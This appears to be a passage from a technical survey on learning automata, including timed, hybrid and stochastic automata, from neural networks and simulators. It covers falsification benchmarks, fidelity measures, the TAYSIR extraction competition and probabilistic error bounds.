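All the figures for FalCAuN in the 2020 and 2021 papers come from the one conventional Simulink transmission, with no neural network in it. The competition is the closest thing to a test on networks. Its benchmarks with a trained component are the same in 2025 and 2026:

| Benchmark | Trained component | FalCAuN's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
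| Levitating magnet | neural network that controls the magnet's position | none |
| Steam condenser | recurrent network that balances energy and cooling water | no violation in ten attempts (2025) |
| Five synthetic systems | the whole system, trained on recorded inputs and outputs | none |

The five synthetic systems are the most similar to a neural simulator, since a trained model replaces the dynamics. The rules for them require piecewise-constant input signals, but FalCAuN supports only signals made of straight lines between control points, so it has no results for these systems in either year. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) states that FalCAuN's configuration was unchanged, with settings for the condenser but none for the magnet.

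The magnet would have been a weak test of learned automata. Its controller should bring the magnet close to each new target position soon after the target changes, and uniform random testing found a violation of this requirement in all ten attempts, after 39 simulations on average.

The condenser is harder to falsify. Its pressure has to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, while the input varies between 3.99 and 4.01. FalCAuN used three input values, 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01, at intervals of one second. In 2025 it found no violation in any attempt, while another tool found one in all ten, after about 45 simulations on average.

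Some competing tools use neural networks to generate the inputs. CRLFal, new in 2026, trains a network by reinforcement learning to do this, and GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5. A violation that these tools find in a conventional model is not evidence about neural controllers.

### After a search that finds nothing

The condenser example shows that a failed search proves little, because the other tool's results show that violations exist. These violations may require input values between FalCAuN's three, or input changes within a second. Even if some sequence of FalCAuN's input symbols does cause a violation, there are more than $10^{16}$ sequences of 35 symbols, and each attempt can simulate at most 1,500.

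The lowest robustness found in a failed search is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so it isn't a safety margin. If the search finds 0.05, the true minimum may still be below zero. Part-X, one of the methods in the competition, estimates how likely violations are in the parts of the input space it hasn't searched. It fits statistical models to the robustness values and assumes that robustness changes continuously within small regions. FalCAuN makes no such estimate. Waga also doesn't assume a bound on the number of states, and uses the method only for testing.

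When FalCAuN fails to find a violation, it still leaves behind a Mealy machine. Waga suggests using this machine to explain why the search failed, which is hard to do with an ordinary optimiser's list of unsuccessful runs. The machines are usually too large to read by eye, with average sizes from 20 to about 1,900 states, but a model checker can search them for the inputs that come closest to breaking the property. For example, if FalCAuN found no violation of "the level stays below 0.9", one can ask the model checker for a run that exceeds 0.85, provided that the output alphabet has a threshold there, and replay it.

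Waga tested how reliable such answers are, using ten machines that FalCAuN had learned while checking the 36 slow-car properties. He checked these machines against four new properties. They predicted 34 violations, but only 5 occurred in the simulator, all of the simplest property, that the speed stays below 90. The other three properties combine a limit on the early speed with a minimum speed at second 28. None of the 24 violations predicted for them occurred, but on average the runs came within about 3 to 4 units of speed of a violation.

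These machines came from tests that steered towards low robustness for other properties, so their accuracy may be uneven. Waga regards them as rough approximations that could be a useful starting point for falsifying a new property.

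## Learning timed and hybrid automata from traces

FalCAuN learns Mealy machines that read inputs and produce outputs at fixed intervals, such as once a second. These machines can measure time only by counting the intervals, and they need a separate state for each count.

Suppose a controller opens a tank's valve when someone presses a button and closes it 3 seconds after the latest press. With steps of 0.1 seconds and the inputs *press* and *wait*, the valve closes on the 30th wait in a row, so the machine has 30 states for the open valve and one for the closed valve. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it has 301 states. Adding a second valve with its own button and a 5-second delay to the 31-state machine gives 31 × 51 = 1,581 states.

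The delay is also hard to discover. The first hypothesis of $L^*$ has two states, and in it the valve stays open forever. The shortest word that distinguishes this hypothesis from the true system is a press followed by 30 waits. In a random sequence where half the inputs are presses, this word first appears after about 2 billion steps on average.

Fixed time steps remain in use because they let ordinary learners work on the traces without modification. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) samples the signals of a network intrusion detector and an aircraft autopilot at a fixed period, uses decision trees to divide the values into ranges, and learns a Moore machine by state merging. The resulting machines had 49% fewer states and transitions on average than machines based on expert-chosen ranges,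 and their accuracy was 42% higher. Both versions used fixed steps, so the comparison doesn't show what clocks would have added. The intrusion detector also outputs its own operating state, such as "Safe" or "Warning", whereas the valve's output doesn't show how much of the delay is left.

### Clocks, timers and hidden resets

A *timed automaton* is a finite automaton with *clocks*, real-valued variables that all increase at the same rate over time. Each transition has a *guard*, a condition that compares clocks with constants, and a set of clocks to reset to zero. For the valve, one clock $c$ and two states are enough. Every press resets $c$, and the closing transition has the guard $c = 3$. Using a finer time unit changes only the constant in the guard.

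A learner sees the actions and their times, but not the resets. Suppose someone presses the button at seconds 0 and 1, and the valve closes at second 4. Either the second press reset the clock and the guard is $c = 3$, or only the first press did and the guard is $c = 4$. Pressing at seconds 0 and 2 distinguishes these cases, because the valve then closes at second 5 if the second press resets the clock and at second 4 if it doesn't. But ten transitions allow 1,024 combinations of resets with one clock and about a million with two. Henry, Jéron and Markey (2020), in *Active learning of timed automata with unobservable resets*, call this the major difficulty of active learning for timed automata.

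Several learners avoid having to guess when clocks reset by restricting the automata. In an *event-recording automaton*, each action has a clock that shows the time since the action last occurred, so the learner knows every reset. A valve that closes 3 seconds after the most recent press fits this class, but one that closes 3 seconds after the first press and ignores later ones does not. Henry and colleagues therefore allow some transitions to reset no clock, and discard a combination of resets as soon as an observation contradicts it.

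Other learners allow only one clock. An early learner of this kind tried combinations of resets by brute force, which limited it to automata with few states. *Active Learning of One-Clock Timed Automata using Constraint Solving* (2022) uses a constraint solver instead, and *A Myhill-Nerode Characterization and Active Learning for One-Clock Timed Automata* (2026) gives a version of the Myhill-Nerode theorem for one-clock timed automata.

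*Active Learning of Deterministic Timed Automata with Myhill-Nerode Style Characterization* (Waga, 2023) presents a learner for deterministic timed automata with any number of clocks. To do so, it uses symbolic queries that each stand for many possible delays, and answering one can take exponentially many runs of the system.

*Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers* (Bruyère, Garhewal and colleagues, 2024) uses timers instead of clocks. A timer counts down from a positive whole number, and when it reaches zero, a *timeout* produces a visible output. In a *Mealy machine with timers*, each state has a set of active timers (none in the start state), and each transition can start at most one timer. The valve again has two states. A press starts a timer at 3, and the timeout closes the valve. The learner still has to find out which transition started a timer, but it can measure when the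 timeout occurs.

### Learning the valve with timers

Bruyère and colleagues extended $L^\#$, the learner that stores its runs in an observation tree. They added a *wait query*, in which the learner lets time pass after a sequence and learns which timers run out, which step started each one, and at what value. The learner can trace a timeout to its cause by shifting an input slightly. If moving the second press from 1.0 to 1.1 seconds moves the closing from 4.0 to 4.1 seconds, then the second press started the timer at a value of 3.

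On the valve, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It presses the button, gets "open", and waits. A timeout after 3 seconds gives "closed", so the press started a timer at 3. The start state has no timer, so the two states are apart and the learner keeps both.
2. It waits again after the timeout. Nothing happens, so this state matches the start state.
3. It presses twice and waits. Shifting the presses shows that the second one started a timer at 3, so the state after two presses matches the state after one.
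4. It proposes the machine with two states, which is correct.

This takes two output queries, three wait queries and one equivalence query. Step 3 works only if the learner treats the timers of the two presses as the same timer. In general, the learner has to consider every way of pairing the timers of two states. If each state has $n$ active timers, there are $n!$ pairings, or 120 for five timers. The number of queries is therefore polynomial in the numbers of states and inputs and the length of the longest separating word, but factorial in the number of timers. If the learner finds a new timer in a state it has already accepted, it restarts state selection but keeps the recorded runs.

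The table compares the number of runs with that of Waga's learner, excluding equivalence queries in both cases. FDDI is a network protocol in which stations take turns sending data.

| System | States | Timers | Runs, timer learner | Runs, Waga's learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 4 | 1 | 23 | 3,057 |
| Car alarm | 8 | 1 | 149 | 66,067 |
| Particle counter | 8 | 1 | 258 | 245,134 |
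| TCP | 11 | 1 | 489 | 11,300 |
| FDDI station | 9 | 2 | at most 1,282 | 118,193 |

Bruyère and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, because a timed automaton and a machine with timers for the same system can differ in size. They also had no conformance test for timed systems, so they answered equivalence queries by comparing each hypothesis with the known target. The table therefore omits testing, which took most of the effort for ordinary Mealy machines.

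Tracing timeouts by shifting inputs only works if timers can always run out at different moments. Checking this for a known machine can take triple-exponential time, and for a black box the user has to assume it. A wait query also needs a time limit, so with a one-minute limit, a valve that closes after an hour looks the same as one that never closes.

### Timed automata from logs

A passive learner can't shift inputs in time, so it helps to restrict learning to automata without hidden resets. In a *real-time automaton*, every transition resets the only clock, so each guard constrains only the time since the previous event. State merging works almost as before, but the learner must also decide where to split the range of delays.

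Suppose a log shows that a pump often crashes after rests of up to 40 seconds and rarely after rests of 55 seconds or more. The boundary can be anywhere in between. An active learner could try 47 seconds, but a passive one has to guess. Real-time automata also can't represent the valve that ignores later presses, because the time left after the second press depends on how long ago the first one was, which the clock no longer records.

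Aichernig and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used genetic programming, which varies and recombines candidate automata, to find a timed automaton that fits the recorded tests, then refined it with equivalence queries.

### Hybrid automata

A *hybrid automaton* has a finite set of modes and a set of real-valued variables. In each mode, differential equations determine how the variables change. For example, a water level can rise quickly in one mode and fall slowly in another. Each transition between modes has a guard, the set of values at which the automaton switches, and a reset function, which can change the values at the switch. Timed automata are essentially the special case in which every variable is a clock that grows at rate 1 and can only be reset to 0.

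The earlier policy fills a tank until the level reaches 200 centilitres, then drains it until the level falls below 100. If it reads the level once a second, fills at 5 centilitres per second and drains at 1, the level goes from 99 to 204 and back in 126 seconds. A machine with one-second steps therefore needs 126 states for the cycle, while a hybrid automaton needs two modes, one for filling and one for draining.

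Most methods learn such an automaton from recorded time series in four steps:

1. *Segment the trace.* Plambeck, Bracht and colleagues (2024), in *FaMoS*, compare a window of samples before each point with a window after it. They shift both windows to start at 0, add up the absolute differences, and cut the trace where the sum peaks. With windows of three samples, the tank's peak at 204 has offsets 0, 5, 10 before it and 0, −1, −2 after it, so the sum is 18. In the middle of a segment it is 0.
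2. *Fit the dynamics.* For the tank, the equations are $x[\tau] = x[\tau-1] + 5$ and $x[\tau] = x[\tau-1] - 1$.
3. *Cluster the segments into modes.* Segments with the same dynamics belong to the same mode.
4. *Infer the guards.* A classifier separates the points where the system switched from the points where it stayed in its mode.

Methods differ in when they fit equations. FaMoS clusters segments by shape and then fits one linear equation to each cluster. *Derivative-Agnostic Inference of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dainarx, which fits equations from the start. It cuts the trace where one equation no longer fits, and puts two segments in the same mode if one equation fits both. This avoids the thresholds that other methods need to judge similarity, but the user has to supply a template of the types of term the equations may contain.

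The learned guards depend heavily on the log. LearnHA, from *Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input–output time-series data* (2023), and Dainarx both learn guards with support vector machines. In the tank's log, the policy keeps filling at 199 and stops at 204, so the boundary falls halfway, at 201.5. A run that starts at level 100 reaches exactly 200, where the policy starts to drain, but the learned automaton fills once more and reaches 205. If the log instead contains only one rise from 100 to 200, the boundary is 197.5, which is too low. With whole-number levels, the automaton then never fills beyond 202, so an analysis would confirm a limit of 203 even though the real tank exceeds it. If the log contains no switch between two modes, Dainarx leaves out that transition.

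### Systems and benchmarks

Niggemann and colleagues built an early system, HyBUTLA, which detects abrupt changes in the signals, turns the traces into a tree, merges the tree's states, and then fits a continuous model to each mode. According to *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018), Medhat and colleagues learned hybrid automata from the inputs and outputs of control systems treated as black boxes. *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts* (2021) describes a method that learns the discrete part with $L^*$ and then finds the dynamics by clustering. POSEHAD, the method in *A Passive Online Technique for Learning Hybrid Automata from Input/Output Traces* (2021), processes one trace at a time and adds a mode when a segment resembles none of the existing modes.

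Plambeck and colleagues tested FaMoS on five simulated systems with one to three outputs and up to eight modes. For each system, they used nine traces of about 2,000 samples and kept one trace for testing. On values scaled to between 0 and 1, the largest error on the test trace was between 0.001 and 0.013, allowing the predicted trace to run up to 0.11 seconds early or late. HAutLearn, an earlier learner for linear dynamics, was about as accurate on three systems but much less accurate on the eight-mode tank system, with an error of 0.187 and a time shift of almost 3 seconds. Its clustering also exceeded the 30-minute limit on three systems, while FaMoS needed at most 15 seconds with its fast clustering method. Plambeck and colleagues tuned the settings for each system, and they note that FaMoS doesn't yet work well with noise or low sampling rates.

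Yu and colleagues ran four learners on 27 benchmarks, 19 with linear dynamics and 8 with nonlinear dynamics or guards. Dainarx learned an automaton for all 27, RIHAND for 25, LearnHA for 13 and FaMoS for 12. The table gives the largest error at any point of the test trace for some of them:

| System | Modes | Outputs | LearnHA | FaMoS | RIHAND | Dainarx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
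| Simple heating | 2 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.213 | 0.183 | 0.010 |
| Cell | 4 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.614 | 3.397 | 0.018 |
| Tank system | 8 | 3 | 0.348 | 0.241 | 0.306 | 0.045 |
| Larger tank system | 12 | 3 | 0.372 | 0.241 | 3.530 | 0.045 |
| Motor, fourth-order | 2 | 2 | failed | failed | failed | 0.000 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 1 | failed | failed | 1.836 | 0.000 |
| Biological system | 2 | 9 | failed | failed | 0.524 | 0.096 |

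FaMoS has an error of 0.241 on the eight-mode tank system in Yu and colleagues' evaluation, but 0.013 in its own evaluation. The different error measures probably explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues compare the traces point by point, so a pump that switches on slightly late briefly produces a large error, while the FaMoS evaluation uses a measure that allows for small time shifts. The settings may also have differed.

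Dainarx found the two correct modes of the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a nonlinear spring, from nine traces of 10,000 points, which it divided into 155 segments. But its template already contained the cubic terms in the oscillator's equations. When a system's equations are unknown, choosing the template is a large part of the problem.

### Neural systems

None of these studies learned a timed or hybrid automaton from a neural simulator or controller, but some of the learners use neural networks themselves. HyBUTLA can use one to model the dynamics within a mode, and a method called DENTA uses one to find the segments.

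Neural simulators would be convenient because anyone can reset them, run them faster than real time and record as many traces as needed, but their errors may be harder to handle. For noisy data, Yu and colleagues assume independent Gaussian noise, which averages out over many samples if it affects the system itself, whereas a network tends to repeat the same error whenever it is in the same state. If the network smooths an abrupt switch into a short curve, a learner may well treat the curve as an extra mode. Plambeck, Schmidt and colleagues address a related problem for conventional systems with a method that favours fewer modes to avoid overfitting to spurious mode changes.

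### What a richer model costs to check

Model checking still works for timed automata. When guards compare a clock only with whole numbers up to 3, it doesn't matter whether the clock shows 1.2 or 1.7. The clock has eight distinguishable positions: 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three gaps between them, and everything above 3. With several clocks, the order in which they reach their next whole number also matters, but the number of combinations is still finite. If the largest constant is 300 because the time unit is 0.01 seconds, there are 602 positions, so in the worst case the long chain of states returns during checking. Tools such as UPPAAL usually avoid this by handling many clock values together. These tools also work for Mealy machines with timers, which are a subclass of timed automata.

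Most questions about general hybrid automata are undecidable, which Tappler and colleagues give as the drawback of the automata that Niggemann's and Medhat's groups learn. A hybrid automaton can simulate a machine with two counters, using its modes as the steps of the machine's program and one variable for each counter. Each variable $x$ stores a count $n$ as $1/2^n$, so the reset $x := x/2$ adds one, $x := 2x$ subtracts one, and the guard $x \geq 0.75$ tests for zero. Marvin Minsky proved that two-counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it ever reaches a given mode. The simulation needs only linear resets and threshold guards, both of which Dainarx can learn.

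For a particular automaton, one can still compute a set that contains every state it can reach, and possibly some that it can't. If this set avoids the forbidden region, the automaton is safe. If the set overlaps the region, the automaton may or may not be safe. A more precise set may show which, but no method can guarantee this for every hybrid automaton. CASTLE's MDPs merge many different states into one and describe the physics much less precisely than a hybrid automaton does, but a model checker can always compute the probability of reaching the goal in such an MDP.

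## Measuring how closely an automaton matches a network

A model checker's result for a learned automaton applies to the network only as far as the two agree. This agreement, called *fidelity*, has to be reported with the measure and input distribution used, because the same automaton can seem almost perfect under one measure and useless under another.

### One automaton, several scores

This example compares the neural simulator of a tank of depth 10 with the one-state machine that never sounds the alarm. The only safety question is whether the alarm can ever sound. The table shows the machine's scores on random fills and drains.

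| Test | Result for the one-state machine |
| --- | --- |
| Words of up to 6 inputs | 100% of words entirely right |
| Words of 10 inputs | 99.9% of words entirely right |
| Words of 10 inputs, counting single outputs | 99.99% of outputs right |
| Words of 100 inputs | 41% of words entirely right |
| Very long words, counting single outputs | 95% of outputs right |
| Can the alarm ever sound? | "No", which is wrong |

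On words of ten inputs, the machine is wrong only when all ten are fills, which happens in one word in 1,024. Most words of 100 inputs reach the top of the tank at some point. In the long run, the water is equally likely to be at any of the ten levels, and half the inputs at the top level are fills, so one output in 20 is an alarm. The machine misses every alarm and still gets 95% of the outputs right.

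An automaton can agree with its target on all short words without being equivalent to it. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) therefore first checks all words of up to six symbols, then separately compares the automaton with the minimal DFA. The one-state machine would pass the first check for any tank with more than six levels.

A fidelity score means little unless the test set is known. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports a fidelity of 100 for all seven languages. The paper's fidelity formula adds up the differences between network and automaton, so a perfect match should score 0. The 100 is presumably a percentage of agreement.

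Tests on sequences longer than the training data can reveal errors that shorter ones miss, as with the transformers that stopped computing Parity correctly. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games of up to 150 moves. Many of them suddenly became very unreliable beyond that length. An automaton that follows the rules of chess would agree with such a network up to move 150 and then disagree, even though the automaton would still be correct. Low agreement on long sequences therefore shows that the two differ, but not which one models the world incorrectly.

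### Scores for random systems

For a stochastic automaton, the usual score is the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability the automaton assigns to recorded traces. Because it averages over everything in the recordings, an error in a rarely visited state hardly affects it. Suppose an automaton of the pump predicts a crash probability of 0.10 for a hot pump instead of 0.24. Each run of a hot pump then lowers the log-likelihood by 0.08 on average. If the test traces contain one such run in 1,000 steps, the average drop is 0.00008 per step, which is too small to notice. Yet in the earlier example, this error cut the predicted chance of a crash within ten consecutive runs from 92% to 65%.

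If the automaton assigns probability 0 to even one recorded trace, its log-likelihood is minus infinity, however well it fits the others.

*Total variation distance* compares the two distributions over the next output directly:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare a language model's predictions with the uniform distribution over the symbols that a DFA allows next. The paper also reports how often the model's most probable symbol is legal, which can be high even when the distance is large. Suppose the DFA allows *a* and *b*. One network gives probability 0.4 to *a* and 0.3 to each of two illegal symbols, and another always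 predicts *a*. The most probable symbol is legal for both, so both score 100%, but the first network produces an illegal symbol 60% of the time when it samples. Their total variation distances from the uniform distribution are 0.6 and 0.5.

One can also compare the probability that a single property holds in the automaton and in the system. Tappler and colleagues did this for the robot that has to reach its goal within 11 steps. The result is easy to interpret, but a good match on one property doesn't show that others match, and errors in different states can cancel out.

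The reward earned by a policy planned on the model is the measure closest to practical use, and CASTLE reports its results this way. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls an agent's real-world performance after training in a simulator the gold standard for judging that simulator, but says it gives little insight into specific failures. Reward also doesn't reveal the model's errors about situations the policy avoids. For example, a policy that rests the pump after every run earns the same reward whether or not the automaton is right about hot pumps.

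Some scores rate the automaton's states instead of its behaviour. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) clusters a recurrent network's hidden vectors into states and uses four such scores. One, purity, compares the labels of the inputs that end in the same state. Pure states are easier to interpret, but the score doesn't test the transitions between them on new sequences.

### The TAYSIR competition

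In spring 2023, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues put 21 trained networks online and asked participants to replace them with simpler models (*TAYSIR Competition*, 2023). They had chosen the 21 from more than 10,000 networks, ranging from simple recurrent networks to transformers. Eleven of the 21 classified sequences as accepted or rejected, and ten assigned them probabilities. More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted at least one model.

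The score, which participants tried to minimise, was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,C \cdot \text{error} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\frac{\text{model's memory}}{\text{network's memory}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\frac{\text{model's time}}{\text{network's time}}.$$

The error measured how much the automaton disagreed with the network, even where the true answers were known. For classification, it was the share of inputs on which the two disagreed, with $C = 1$. For probabilities, it was the mean squared error, scaled up by $C$ because the values were tiny.

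The winning team, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), treated the networks as black boxes in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They used $L^*$ or Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm with their guided tests, and also tested the validation sequences. Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm needs about one round per state, so they could stop it early when a network had no small automaton. For the second track, they sorted the network's outputs on the validation data, divided them into 10 to 200 equal-sized groups, and used the groups as the output symbols of a Moore machine.

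The table shows the team's results on some of the classification tasks. The error is the organisers' figure on hidden test data.

| Task | Network | Network's own accuracy | Automaton | Disagreement with the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | simple recurrent | 99.8% | 7,708 states | 7.5% |
| 2 | simple recurrent | 99.8% | 8 states | 0% |
| 6 | LSTM | 99.7% | 18 states | 0.002% |
| 8 | GRU, protein data | 73.0% | no useful structure found | 32.7% |
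| 9 | simple recurrent | 63.9% | stopped after 200 rounds | 0.7% |
| 11 | LSTM, protein data | 59.8% | stopped after 500 rounds | 0.8% |

On task 6, an 18-state automaton agreed with the network on 99.998% of the hidden test data but was not equivalent to it. Stronger tests found many separating words, and the automaton grew substantially. On task 2, eight states were enough for a perfect score, but stronger tests produced ten. On task 1, the 7,708-state automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation sequences but was wrong on 7.5% of the hidden ones. The team had used the validation sequences as tests during learning, so agreement on them was no longer evidence about new data.

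Agreement also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as giving the same answer to every sequence. Several rival entries seem to have done this. On task 9, for example, one entry disagreed with the network on 7.2584% of the test data and another on 92.7416%, which add up to exactly 100%. A fixed answer could therefore reach about 93% agreement. On task 8, the winning team's automaton did only 0.02 percentage points better than what was probably a fixed answer. On task 11, the team's automaton copied the network well, but the network was right less than 60% of the time.

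The scoring rule also caused problems. Several teams reproduced the networks of tasks 2 to 7 almost perfectly, so memory use decided the ranking. But even a model that always returned a fixed value used about 120 megabytes in the organisers' setup, and this overhead changed with library versions. On task 2, an entry with one error in 100,000 ranked above two with none because it used less memory.

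On the second track, the team won nine of the ten tasks. Eyraud and colleagues write that it won all of them, but their table lists another team first on task 8. All the mean squared errors were below one in a million, but squared error can be tiny even when the relative error is large. If the network gives a sequence probability $10^{-5}$ and the automaton gives it $10^{-8}$, the automaton is off by a factor of 1,000, but the squared error is only about $10^{-10}$.

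The competition's networks were small. The transformer on the second track had eight layers of width 256. Later studies of sequence models often start instead with an automaton known to be correct and a network that may or may not have learned it.

### Does a network keep the right states?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based two scores on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Their networks predict the next symbol of a sequence, and the researchers count a continuation as possible if the network gives each of its symbols a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

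- *Compression* tests whether the network treats histories alike if they lead to the same state of the true automaton. For each pair of such histories, one samples 30 continuations from the first and checks whether all of them are possible after the second. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0.
- *Distinction* tests whether the network tells different states apart. For two histories that lead to different states, one collects the shortest continuations that are valid after one and invalid after the other. Recall is the share of these that the network separates correctly. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that are correct.

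A network that has learned the tank should predict the same continuations after fill-fill-fill and after drain-fill-fill-fill, which a compression test checks. It should predict different continuations after three fills and after four, which a distinction test checks. Both scores are necessary because the one-state machine passes every compression test and fails every distinction test. In terms of $L^*$, a compression error means the network has more states than the true automaton, and a distinction error often means it has merged some of the automaton's states.

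Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of directions. They also tested two existing networks for the board game Othello, and tested language models on puzzles about seating three people.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
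| Taxi, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, seating puzzles | 0.21 | not measured | 0.56 |

All three taxi networks predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. According to the paper's text, no language model had a compression score above 0.40, but its results table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

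Legal next moves are weak evidence that a model represents the state of the board. In a simplified version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. With 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The low scores coincided with fragile behaviour. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the network trained on shortest routes completed 66% of its routes without an illegal turn, compared with 99% before. With 10% replaced, it completed 6%. The network trained on random routes still completed 51% when 75% of its turns were replaced.

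The compression score is strict because a pair fails if even one of its 30 continuations fails. If each continuation failed independently with probability 2.3%, half of the pairs would fail, as they do for random routes. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the network confuses half of all intersections.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the random-route network. They could read the taxi's intersection correctly for both histories in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The failures came later in the ride. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still gave the correct intersection for both histories in 99.8% of cases. Thousands of intersections share a small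 part of the network's activation space, and the signal for the current one weakens far from the goal, so the network sometimes acts as if the taxi were elsewhere.

This finding changes the explanation but not the effect on an extracted automaton. If the network makes an illegal turn 60 steps after one history but not after the other, the two histories are not Myhill-Nerode equivalent, so an exact automaton needs separate states for them, even if the network's map is perfect.

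Balogh and Jelasity consider the probability threshold arbitrary and instead look for single errors. Their strongest method plays chess against the network and always picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. On test games, the networks trained on their largest data sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Against the strongest method, a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of the games. One trained on 16 million human games did so in fewer than 40%, but in 86% when the games started with 60 random legal moves. The errors are real violations, like those from black-box checking, but their frequency is weak evidence of how often the networks err in ordinary play.

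Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network uses the right states when it learns a new task. They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled examples, and compared its predictions for other inputs. Inputs that lead to the same state should get the same label, and those that lead to different states should often get different ones. In Othello and in a simple grid task, the networks tended to group states by their legal next moves instead. This is also the first grouping $L^*$ makes when its table has only single inputs as columns, as with levels 0, 1 and 2 of the four-level tank.

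### How small errors add up over time

For random systems, an error at each step can be small and still ruin a prediction about a long run. Let $P$ be the network's distribution over output sequences and $Q$ the automaton's. Suppose that after every history, their distributions for the next output differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Then for any event $A$ that the first $H$ outputs decide,

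$$|P(A)-Q(A)| \;\leq\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

The proof runs the two side by side:

1. If two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, one can draw a pair of outputs, one from each, so that they match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. Give the network and the automaton the same inputs. As long as all their outputs have matched, they have the same history, so the next outputs match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
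3. All $H$ outputs therefore match with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$.
4. The event can happen in one run and not in the other only if some output differs, which has probability at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 0.63, and no better bound is possible in general. If a simulator crashes with probability 0.01 at each step and the automaton never crashes, the error at each step is exactly 0.01, and their probabilities of crashing within 100 steps differ by 0.63. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 over 100 steps requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0005.

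The bound also holds when a scheduler chooses the inputs based on the outputs so far, so the highest probability over all such schedulers is off by at most the same amount.

The condition "after every history" is essential, because an automaton has only its current state to predict from. It can meet the condition only if its state contains everything in the history that affects the future. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use the term *belief state* for such a summary. If $b$ is a belief state for a history $h$, then for every bounded function $f$ of the future,

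$$\mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid b] = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid h].$$

They also note that training a transformer to predict the next symbol doesn't guarantee that its last hidden vector is a belief state, because the transformer can look up earlier symbols when needed.

Measuring the error per automaton state hides violations of this condition. When state merging joined the pump's cold and hot states, the merged state's crash probability of 12.8% matched the log, so its error on that log is 0. This would suggest that it predicts runs of any length perfectly. Measured separately after each history, the error is 0.028 for a cold pump and 0.112 for a hot one, which is why its prediction for ten runs in a row was much too low.

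If one can only estimate the average error, a weaker bound still applies. The difference is at most $H$ times the average total variation distance per step, conditioned on the full history and averaged over histories from the network's own runs. This average depends on how the inputs were chosen, so the bound holds only for inputs chosen the same way.

### Sampling the network directly

To estimate the probability of one property under one fixed policy, nobody needs an automaton. One can run the network $n$ times and count how often the property holds. By Hoeffding's bound,

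$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent runs give an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this takes 738 runs, whatever the size of the network and the length of the runs, and without any assumption about states.

Getting the same guarantee through an automaton takes far more data. For runs of 100 steps, each step's error has to be about 0.0005 or less. By the same formula, estimating one crash probability that precisely takes about 7 million visits, and every combination of state and input needs its own visits. In practice the errors partly cancel, so automata often do much better than this worst case, but confirming this for a particular automaton requires checking it against the network.

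When the inputs are not fixed, an automaton has an advantage over direct sampling, because a model checker can find the automaton's best or worst scheduler, while sampling measures one scheduler at a time. In Tappler and colleagues' first gridworld, for example, $L^*$ used 3.1 million outputs, enough for about 280,000 runs of 11 steps. Those runs would estimate the probability of reaching the goal to within about 0.003, as the learned model did, but only if the best scheduler were already known. It is sensible to take the scheduler from the automaton and estimate the probability from fresh runs of the network, as ProbBBC does.

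Researchers can answer new questions from stored traces, without an automaton, if the inputs came from the same policy and the traces are long enough. Reusing one automaton for many questions is therefore a smaller advantage than it seems. The automaton helps when a question involves a different policy or a longer run, but its errors are also hardest to check in those cases. For deterministic systems, it can also be used to find possible violations to test on the network, as in black-box checking.

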